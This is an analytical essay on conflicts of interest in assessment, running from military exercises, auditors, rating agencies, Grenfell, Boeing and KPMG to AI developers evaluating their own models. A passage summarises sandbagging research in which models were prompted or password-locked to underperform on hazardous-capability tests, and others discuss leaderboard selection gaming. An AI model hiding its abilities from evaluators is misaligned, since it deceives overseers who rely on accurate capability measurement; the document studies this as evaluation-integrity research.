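The last decision damaged the test most. Blue was supposed to understand the enemy well enough to identify the people and connections he depended on. It failed to find the enemy commander, and the control group gave it the answer. Van Riper said it was hard to see how anyone could use a scripted event to assess the concepts.

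### The organisers' reply

At the September briefing, Kernan denied that the command had decided the result in advance. He said Congress had directed the command to combine live forces with simulation. American troops were already fighting in Afghanistan, and the services could spare their people and equipment only briefly. The large transport aircraft were available for 36 hours, and the whole experiment had about 17 days. In a real war, Blue would have waited for chemical contamination to clear or landed somewhere else. During the exercise, it had few other training areas to use in the United States, and the aircraft would have left if it had waited.

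The staff and computers were under strain as well. The organisers had linked 42 models and simulations that the services had designed for other purposes, and they worried that the whole system would crash. Kernan called the event "an experiment in experimenting". He also thought it wrong to waste the time of thousands of troops who had come to train.

He also argued that Van Riper, the opposing commander, had seen only part of the exercise, because Van Riper had deliberately avoided information about Blue and so knew little about the limits on the control group. Van Riper's report partly supports this. In it, he criticised Blue for carrying out almost no information operations, such as broadcasts meant to weaken the enemy's morale. Control staff told him afterwards that there had been many, but that for some reason nobody had transmitted the material to his team.

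Kernan's last argument was that the scripting served what the command wanted to learn. In one case, he said, the organisers forced Blue into a risky raid to see how quickly its commanders could plan with new intelligence, and whether the raid succeeded mattered less. This is a good defence of the scripting for conclusions about planning and communications, such as the finding that Blue's commander lost contact for only about 15 minutes while directing the landings on the move. It does not extend to the exercise's hypothesis, which was about defeating a determined enemy.

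Cash added that the command used "red teams" as well as opposing forces to challenge ideas. Red teams look for weaknesses in a concept from the day someone starts writing it. He said he wanted concepts to fail so that the command could repair or drop them, and that it had dropped some. He conceded that the operational net assessment had failed to warn Blue's staff about the attack on the fleet, and that the organisers had expected this failure before Red struck. His openness with reporters about this suggests that the organisers were not determined to declare every idea a success.

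### Careers, budgets and logistics

The *Proceedings* article explains that the George W. Bush administration wanted smaller, faster forces with better information, and that the ground forces stood to lose troops if this view prevailed. Cash said that political leaders had linked the experiment's results to budgets, and that it was "amazing how we all listen very, very carefully" once budgets come up. Zenko goes further, saying that the command and the office of Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, were determined to validate the principles behind Rumsfeld's reforms.

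There is less evidence that officers were protecting their own careers. Bell lost his fleet in the exercise but became a four-star general soon afterwards. Van Riper had already retired, which protected him, but he had his own reason to want a particular result. He had long doubted the new concepts, and according to Zenko he set out to win to expose their weaknesses.

Logistics accounts for most of the night limits, for returning the ships and for silencing Red's air defences before the landings. In one of the messages that Van Riper presents as evidence of scripting, the writer says that staff were setting conditions because a real-world event was driving the simulation. This explanation is more credible than it would be from a press officer, because the writer was addressing colleagues during the exercise and had no reporters to persuade.

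It explains other decisions less well. The definition of success came before any shortage of aircraft. A 36-hour window cannot explain orders issued from 29 July to 9 August, although the 17-day limit may explain some of the later ones. In Zenko's account, the ruling on the 21 missiles in Unified Vision came from an assumption about sensors and was unrelated to live troop movements. The organisers gave three reasons for banning chemical weapons. All three may be true, but only the one about the aircraft depends on the live forces.

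Practical limits did not force anyone to present the results as a fair test. The organisers could have treated the landings as training and judged the concept only on the days before they took control of Red. Budgets and loyalty to the concept are a more plausible explanation for how the results were presented, because an honest description would have required no aircraft and very little staff time.

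The command's claims are less clear than critics suggest. Zenko writes that officials told the press they had validated all 11 major concepts, and a report in the trade magazine SIGNAL also described the experiment as having "tested and validated" concepts. But Kernan said in his briefing that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which reviews the command's recommendations, according to GAO's *Military Transformation* (2002). He said effects-based operations and the operational net assessment needed more work, though he still called effects-based operations a sound concept and expected it to become doctrine.

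The two concepts that went forward were a permanent headquarters team and a group to coordinate with civilian agencies. Observers can judge both partly by how well staff worked together, so a guaranteed victory weakens the evidence about them less.

U.S. Joint Forces Command eventually admitted the scripting in its 752-page *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, which the public could not see until 2010 at the earliest. The report, which Zenko quotes, says that Red's freedom was "eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a Blue victory. Its abstract describes the experiment as the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Both statements could be true if earlier assessments were worse, but someone who read only the abstract would think much better of the evidence than someone who reached the admission.

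### Reports that everyone expects to be false

In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College described a more routine problem than Millennium Challenge, drawing largely on discussions with army officers. The army required so much training and so many reports that units had no time to complete them all. An earlier count found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Officers still had to certify that their units had complied, and many signed for work that the units had not done.

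Wong and Gerras found that officers seldom thought of this as lying. They spoke of ticking boxes or giving headquarters what it wanted. The superiors who received the reports had often signed similar ones themselves and had little reason to question them. Interviews cannot establish how often false reporting occurs, but they show how it can persist even when no one gains much from a particular report. An officer who reported honestly would appear to be the only one whose unit had fallen short, and the requirements as a whole would still be impossible to meet.

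The Air Force's nuclear missile crews faced a similar demand for perfection. NPR's *To Stop Cheating, Nuclear Officers Ditch The Grades* (2014) reports that launch officers took three tests a month on the weapons and their codes. The pass mark was 90%, but one lieutenant said his superiors treated anyone who scored 90 as a D student. A former officer said the choice was to accept lower marks and have "not much of a career", or to join colleagues who helped one another cheat.

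In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been texting test answers to each other. Investigators eventually implicated 100 officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but could not substantiate the allegations against nine of them. The commander of the missile wing resigned. The Air Force also moved nine other leaders to staff posts because they had failed to supervise the crews properly, though none had taken a direct part in the cheating.

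Soon after the first disclosures, the Air Force had almost all its missile officers retake the test. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 451 of 472 (95.6%) passed, and that a Pentagon spokesman called this in line with historical averages. This is reasonably good evidence that most of the force knew the material well enough to pass. If many had been passing only by cheating, the pass rate should have fallen on a retest that the whole service was watching.

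The retest is much weaker evidence about the officers who cheated. The 34 investigators had implicated by then did not take it. Some of the other 66 may have been among the 472 who did, but the overall figure doesn't show their results separately. Officers also knew the test was coming and, with the scandal under way, may have studied more than usual.

The pass rate was a poor measure of this cheating. Officers had reason to cheat even if they could pass on their own, because their careers depended on scoring close to 100. An officer who knew 93% of the answers and copied the rest would drop from 100 to 93 on an honest retest and still pass, leaving the pass rate unchanged. To see the effect, the Air Force would have had to compare the full distribution of scores before and after.

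Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that more supervisors in the examination rooms could have dealt with the cheating itself, but she wanted to address wider problems in the missile force (Garamone, *Air Force addresses aspects of cheating scandal*). The Air Force made the tests pass-fail and stopped recording individual scores. It also gave more weight in promotions to crews' performance in a launch simulator and their reputation among colleagues.

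This removes the reward for raising a 93 to a 100 but leaves a strong reward for raising an 88 to a 90, and New York's examinations showed how much manipulation can occur around a pass mark. The retest suggests that few missile officers would score below that mark, so the remaining temptation probably affects a small group. The change also loses information, since a commander can no longer tell an officer who barely passed from one who knew everything. Career pressure may also shift to simulator assessments, where cheating by text message is harder but assessors have more room for favouritism. NPR's report appeared too early to show whether cheating had declined.

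### Reviews after an exercise

The American military also has a practice meant to make failure easier to admit. At the army's National Training Center in California, visiting units fight a resident opposing force and often lose. They then discuss the battle in an after-action review, where trainers ask what the unit intended, what happened, why it happened and what the unit should do differently. The participants do much of the talking. The review is ungraded and is meant to help the unit perform better next time.

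Cash, who had commanded the centre before he joined Joint Forces Command, explained that the opposing commander there doesn't have complete freedom either, because trainers use the opposing force to create the conditions a unit needs to practise against. This doesn't harm the review, because the unit already knows the standard it must meet and nobody is using the battle to decide whether that standard is right.

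Cash held a review on every day of Millennium Challenge to establish what the organisers had learned about the concept. Bell said openly that Red had "sunk my damn navy", and Zenko reports that Bell set up about 20 red teams in his later commands. That is encouraging, but it is one general's experience, and the story was easier for him to tell after his promotion. Van Riper also spoke at a review, at Kernan's invitation, and submitted his written report, but according to Zenko he never received any feedback on it.

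At the 1 August review, Bell described a planned special-forces operation against a terrorist group and praised it as a sign that the operational net assessment worked. But Van Riper records that the information had come from a special-forces cell in the control group. Staff connected the operation to the assessment's database only afterwards, in coordination with Red. In September, Cash told reporters that the net assessment had led a commander to use a small force instead of a large one, in what appears to be the same operation.

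## Auditors and certifiers paid by those they assess

Joint Forces Command both invented and judged the concepts in Millennium Challenge. Many industries avoid this by using an outside firm to audit, inspect or certify, and regulators, lenders and customers rely on its report. But the assessed party usually hires and pays that firm. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues wrote that they knew of no audit market without this arrangement.

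An assessor is dependent when it relies on the party it assesses for income or future work. This dependence can arise in four ways, and a rule that prevents one may not prevent the others.

- Choice of assessor: the assessed party can look for a lenient assessor and avoid strict ones.
- Payment: the assessed party can make the fee depend on what the report says.
- Repeat business: an assessor that gives a bad report may lose next year's contract.
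- Other services: the assessor may sell the same client advice or training worth more than the assessment itself.

Letting companies choose their assessors can bias results even if every assessor is honest. Suppose two out of five honest auditors would pass a borderline factory. If a regulator assigns one of the five at random, the factory has a 40% chance of passing. If the factory knows the auditors' habits and chooses one itself, it passes every time. The other three channels affect the assessor's own judgement, because a strict report costs the assessor money.

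### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of its more polluting factories since 1996, when its High Court decided that government inspections weren't enforcing pollution limits. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

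The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed recertification every two years, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. These rules achieved little. Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

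The researchers and the regulator tested a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010, in an experiment covering all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a four-part treatment and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
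- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the probability but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

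Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the untreated plants. The auditors there did not know that back-checks were possible, and the results did not affect their pay. The back-checks gave the researchers a second measurement of the same pollutants at plants in both groups.

At the untreated plants, auditors reported that 7% of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, were over the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59%. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, much as exam scores in New York clustered at the pass mark.

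| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the treatment group | 39% | 14% |

The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checks found. An auditor trying only to make a client look good would have had no reason to raise a low figure. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a narrow pass by default was cheaper than taking a proper sample, so cost-cutting probably explains part of the error.

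Across all pollutants, auditors at untreated plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The treatment cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. About 30% of plants in each group filed no report in a given year. After the researchers adjusted for differences between plants that filed and plants that didn't, the reduction was 19 points. Some false reporting remained, as the 39% in the table shows.

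In 2010, fifteen audit firms worked both at plants under the new rules and at plants under the old ones. They reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The overall difference depends partly on a few untreated plants with extreme readings, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

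The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Accurate reports mattered most to these plants because the regulator seldom threatened a plant with closure or ordered its power cut off when a reading was slightly over the limit, but did one or the other in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

A second part of the project tested the effect of more frequent government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the project's funder, gives preliminary results. Doubling inspections from two to four a year increased citations for violations but did not significantly reduce pollution.

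### How much the change of payer contributed

Every treated plant in the experiment had its auditor chosen and paid by someone else, and its auditor also faced back-checks and was paid for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, so the experiment can't show that auditors tell the truth when someone else pays them, although it is often cited as proof of this. A regulator could add back-checks and pay for accuracy while still letting plants choose and pay their auditors, but nobody knows how much of the 80% reduction this would achieve.

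Some evidence concerns individual parts of the treatment. Reported pollution at treated plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests the bonus mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work at an untreated plant had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at other untreated plants, presumably because they expected more checks.

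No comparable evidence isolates the effect of changing who pays the auditor. The fee also rose from about 24,000 to 45,000 rupees when the pool took over, so even a study of payment alone would have to separate the source of the money from the amount. Higher fees by themselves probably had little effect, because firms that worked in both groups had the extra income when auditing either group but reported more accurately only at the treated plants.

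Duflo and colleagues expect the parts of the scheme to depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they could not afford to take the measurements. This reasoning is convincing, and it is a reason not to expect most of the benefit from copying only one part, such as the payment from a common pool that some people now propose for AI evaluators.

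The researchers tentatively estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. They say these figures rest on strong assumptions, and they warn that the effect could fade after two years if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with auditors.

Gujarat later changed its audit scheme to reduce conflicts of interest (Mongabay India, *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025). On 29 August 2025, India's national government issued its own audit rules, which create a profession of registered environment auditors (Law and Other Things, *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*). The rules provide for random assignment (Policy Circle, *Environment Audit Rules 2025*), but Mongabay India reports that they do not mention the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid.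 If plants still negotiate the fee, a randomly assigned auditor may have little reason to favour a plant to get work next year, but a strong reason to spend less on measurements now.

### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

A change in who paid American bond-rating agencies comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. Companies borrow by issuing bonds, and rating agencies grade the risk that the companies won't repay. Agencies once charged the investors who read the ratings. Moody's began charging the issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did so in July 1974.

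Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general change in the economy or in bond quality should have affected both agencies' ratings, so comparing the two controls for such changes.

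S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category. As a result, investors accepted yields about 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) lower, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, so the average combines larger rises for some bonds with no rise for others. The published version of the study, *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012), measured a greater conflict by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

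This is good evidence that the payer mattered, but it covers one switch by one company half a century ago. The comparison assumes that nothing else changed S&P's ratings relative to Moody's in 1974. Higher ratings also aren't necessarily less accurate. S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid, since bond buyers benefit when a cautious rating lowers the price. Researchers would need to compare the ratings with later defaults to find out. Still, S&P raised its ratings where it had most to gain, so the fee is a more likely explanation than better judgement.

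Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than similar firms, but did not default less often. The ratings advantage was larger among firms with more reason to pressure the agency or to manipulate the information they gave it. Investors seemed to notice, because they demanded higher yields on these firms' bonds and relied less on the rating as the relationship lengthened.

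Charging investors instead of issuers can also bias ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold extra capital against poorly rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them buy a higher-yielding bond without holding that extra capital. A payer who uses the rating to satisfy a regulator may want it inflated as much as the issuer does.

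The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that charging issuers gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. Its evidence is that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the bonds in roughly the right order. But the order would have been the same if they had rated every bond two grades too high, and investors who took the top grade to mean almost no risk would still have lost money. AI developers' risk thresholds also depend on the level of a score, so ranking models correctly would not be enough.

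### Fire tests before Grenfell

In June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building with combustible panels and insulation. In its final report, published in September 2024, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry blamed "systematic dishonesty" by manufacturers, along with failures by governments and the fire service (BBC, *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths*). The manufacturers needed fire tests and certificates to sell their products for tall buildings, and they paid outside bodies for both.

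Celotex made most of the insulation boards. The Independent reports that the inquiry found the company set out to mislead customers so that it could enter a market that its rival Kingspan dominated. In 2014 Celotex tested a wall containing its RS5000 boards at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that became private in 1997. The wall also contained two sets of fire-resistant boards. The inquiry found that BRE was complicit, and the published description of the test omitted the fire-resistant boards. The wall passed, and the result was valid for a wall with the added protection, but builders took it as evidence about a wall without it.

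Arconic sold the outer panels, Reynobond 55 PE, as flat sheets, which other firms cut and then either riveted to a building or folded into hanging trays called cassettes. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that all the fire tests to British or European standards, and the certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), applied to panels in these finished forms. Arconic's tests had shown that cassettes, the form used at Grenfell, burned much more dangerously than riveted panels. The inquiry concluded that Arconic withheld this from the BBA, whose certificate did not warn of the difference. In a statement printed by The Independent, Arconic says it did not mislead any certification body.

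The inquiry thought that commercial interest had weakened both assessors. BRE wanted to accommodate existing customers, and the BBA had not reconciled its need to attract customers with the rigour that readers of its certificates expected. But the inquiry also blamed incompetence at the BBA, which failed to follow its own checks. The BBA could have been just as careless about missing test results with guaranteed public funding. It could also have refused a certificate until it saw those results, even though manufacturers paid it.

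Financial dependence also affected the inspection of finished designs. Builders in England could hire a private inspector instead of using the local council. According to the inquiry, the largest of these inspectors, the National House Building Council, was unwilling to upset the builders who were its customers. The inquiry recommended that an independent panel consider whether people with a commercial interest should carry out these inspections.

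### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of airliner, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's own engineers. Since 2009 Boeing has run a unit of these engineers and has largely chosen its members. These engineers are supposed to act for the FAA when they approve a design, but Boeing pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

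Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The US House transportation committee examined the aircraft's certification in its final report of September 2020, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*.

A whistleblower gave the committee the results of a survey that Boeing conducted in November 2016, during certification. Of the authorised representatives who answered, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey did not measure how often pressure changed a decision. Fear of reporting could have led some people to give reassuring answers or none, so the true share who perceived pressure may have been higher.

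The committee also found failures to pass on information to the FAA. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several authorised representatives knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Later, Boeing discovered that a warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. One of its representatives agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and the FAA did not learn of the fault until after the first crash.

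Being paid by Boeing explains these silences better than it explains the FAA's own decisions. The committee described cases in which FAA managers, whom Boeing did not pay, sided with the company against their own specialists. There are also practical reasons to delegate. The FAA's acting head told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Boeing's engineers also know its aircraft better than new recruits would. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each representative and made it an offence for supervisors to interfere with them.

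### KPMG and the inspectors' list

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created an outside body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board checks a sample of each firm's audits for mistakes. Fees on listed companies provide most of its funding, and an accounting firm can't choose its inspectors or refuse to pay them. This arrangement largely closes three of the four channels of dependence, and the board doesn't sell advice.

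KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had done badly in inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. In 2015 KPMG hired a former member of the board's staff, who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. In 2016 and 2017 the firm received further lists from inside the board. The Commission alleged that the employee who leaked those lists was hoping for a job at KPMG. Inspectors who aren't paid by the firms they assess can still depend on them for future work.

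Senior KPMG staff used the 2016 list to review the selected audits again before the inspectors arrived, and in some cases the firm revised its working papers. The plan ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it. In June 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's order.

Inspecting a few dozen audits is useful because the sample represents the thousands that nobody inspects. If a firm makes mistakes in 40% of its audits and then repairs most of those on the inspection list, inspectors might find mistakes in 10% of their sample while the rate elsewhere stays at 40%. The repaired audits are better, so examining them more carefully would not reveal the problem. KPMG's staff repaired audits they knew would be inspected, much as Volkswagen's software reduced its diesel cars' emissions when it detected a test.

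The same SEC order describes cheating on internal training tests, some of which the firm had introduced because of an earlier SEC case. Auditors shared answers, and some lowered a test's pass mark by altering its web address. A few passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct. Like the officers at Malmstrom, these auditors had jobs that required them to follow procedures exactly, and they could expect punishment if caught.

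### Reputation and liability

Defenders of client-paid assessment argue that an assessor's main asset is its reputation. A certificate is worth buying only if other people believe it, and an assessor with hundreds of clients would be foolish to risk them all to please one. Courts and regulators can also punish false reports. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after its work for Enron led to a criminal prosecution.

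Evidence from Gujarat gives this argument some support. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares the audit firms working at the untreated plants. Of the 17 firms whose accuracy the researchers could measure, 15 reported lower readings on average than the back-checks found, and the worst underreported by 1.5 standard deviations. A few were close to accurate, and they seemed to earn more. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of accuracy was associated with a 12% higher audit fee, though with so few firms the difference could be due to chance.

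Plants with more accurate auditors received fewer costly penalties. Duflo and colleagues think cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. The head of the regulator said it knew which auditors were good and which were bad. Even so, most plants bought inaccurate reports. Reputation supported a small market for honest auditors but did not make the others honest, because plants with something to hide wanted auditors known for leniency.

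Consulting work gave the same auditors another reason to keep their clients happy. In 2010, 44% of the untreated plants hired an environmental consultant, often under pressure from the regulator. They paid an average of about 34,000 rupees, compared with 23,000 for an audit. More accurate auditors seemed to earn more from consulting too, but this estimate is also imprecise. In this market, there is no sign that the best-paid consultants were the most lenient auditors.

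Reputation can discipline assessors only if readers learn fairly soon that a report was wrong. In Gujarat, back-checks usually revealed wrong reports within weeks, but outside the experiment nobody routinely repeated the auditors' measurements. The false impression from Celotex's 2014 test lasted until after the fire in 2017, and it can take ten years of defaults to judge a set of bond ratings. In the meantime, a respected name makes a wrong certificate more persuasive. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may work better in markets with a few large assessors (KPMG is one such firm), but say that recent American experience shows it isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

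Liability has the same weakness. If an auditor gains *G* from a false report and has a probability *p* of being caught and losing *L*, it loses by lying only when *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. Gujarat could already strike off dishonest auditors, which made *L* large, but *p* was close to zero. If losing its certificate would cost an auditor 50 times what it gains from one false reading, a 1% chance of discovery would not deter it, because the expected loss would be half the gain. At a 20% chance, the expected loss would be ten times the gain.

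An auditor who lies routinely also faces the risk many times. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of being back-checked, the chance of at least one back-check in ten visits is about 89%. This assumes that the auditor can't find out in advance which visits will be back-checked. KPMG had a list of the audits that would be inspected, so it could safely have left its other audits as they were.

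## How developers' interests enter their own evaluations

An AI developer that evaluates its own model chooses the tasks, runs them, marks the answers and decides what to publish. It therefore knows in advance what the test will cover, whereas KPMG needed leaked documents to learn which audits the inspectors would examine. The developer's evaluators also depend on it for their pay, as Boeing's authorised engineers depended on Boeing.

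In a few cases, the published evidence on how developers use this control shows distortion, meaning that someone reported a result more favourable than the underlying data supported. Far more often it shows only opportunity, meaning that people with a stake in the result controlled a choice that could have changed it, but outsiders can't tell whether they took advantage of it.

### Deciding how hard to try

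Elicitation gives developers a lot of room to influence a result, because a small change in effort can decide it. The model described earlier, which succeeds in one independent attempt out of five, scores 20% with one attempt per task and about 89% with ten. If the danger threshold is 50%, the model falls below it with three attempts (49%) and above it with four (59%). A developer that preferred a low score could allow three attempts and cite the cost of a fourth, and most readers would find that reasonable.

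An outsider can't correct for this from the average score alone. The 89% figure holds only if the model has the same one-in-five chance on every task. If it always solved a fifth of the tasks and never solved the rest, it would score 20% with either one attempt or ten. An outsider would need the results for each task to tell these two models apart.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a system card (the report a developer issues with a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6. The model scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, counting a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. It scored 66% on another set, CyberGym, with one attempt at each task. Anthropic labelled both figures correctly and drew the cautious conclusion that the model had outgrown its cyber tests. But a reader who missed the labels could easily attribute the whole gap to CyberGym being harder.

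A model's scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through a long task, can affect its results as much as the number of attempts it gets. On one automated test in the same card, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one. A tester with only the standard scaffold would have measured less than half of what the model could do on that test.

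A developer could also hide an ability on purpose. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) pointed out that both developers and models may have reasons to want an evaluation to understate a model's abilities. They prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of the time, to do worse on questions about hazardous subjects while maintaining their scores on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide particular knowledge unless the user supplied a password. A dishonest developer could give evaluators the locked version and keep the password. The experiments showed that this was possible but provided no evidence that any developer had done it.

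Anthropic's card contains some evidence of the opposite habit, in two reporting choices that commercial interest alone would not explain. The company tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 from different points in its training, including versions without the usual safety training, and many of its results on dangerous capabilities come from whichever snapshot scored highest. On one tool-use benchmark, it reported 59.5% in its main results because it had used the same effort setting throughout, and put the 62.7% from a lower setting in a footnote.

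### The best of 27 variants

Selection can inflate a score even when every test is fair. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million contests between models on Chatbot Arena. It found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and could then publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a leaderboard for image tasks. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories tested none.

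Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good. Because only a limited number of people voted, each measured score differs from the true score by a random error, whose typical size is called the standard error. A single variant has only about a 2% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is almost half. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is about two standard errors above the true level. If a developer publishes only this score, the published score is too high even though the votes behind it are honest.

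Singh and colleagues, many of whom work for the AI developer Cohere, tried a small version of this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects that the two intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. This is correct, but the developer benefits from that noise by keeping whichever copy the voters happened to favour.

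The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper reports a gain of roughly 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and roughly 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that these numbers depend on the researchers' arbitrary choice of how much the simulated variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5 points. The table shows the average excess of the best score at both levels of noise, assuming the variants are equally good.

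| Equal variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 11 points | Excess if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

LMArena also pointed out that the excess fades as the public votes on the released model. If the score pools old and new votes, an excess of 22 points after 2,000 test votes falls to 11 after another 2,000 and to about 2 after another 18,000. This protects people who check the leaderboard months later more than those who read about it on launch day. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

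The variants that developers test in practice are seldom equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both strong candidates on the company's internal measures. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may reflect a real preference among voters. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, and that any large gain has to come from real improvement.

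The improvement may be confined to the leaderboard, though. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, whose results correlate closely with Arena's. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but brought limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena responded that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI model, so the result doesn't measure gains on the leaderboard itself.

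Before the paper appeared, Meta had publicly answered a related complaint, that the version of Llama 4 Maverick with a high Arena score was not the version people could download. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name, but the leaderboard's operators said in a statement reprinted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. The Maverick entry comes closer to distortion than the private testing does, because readers took a score for one model as evidence about another.

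The evidence on the 27 private variants is weaker because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the variants' scores, so they couldn't measure what Meta gained by choosing among them. LMArena says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as LMArena's system could handle. In an earlier reply, it stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison found that reply disappointing because the criticism was about the unpublished scores.

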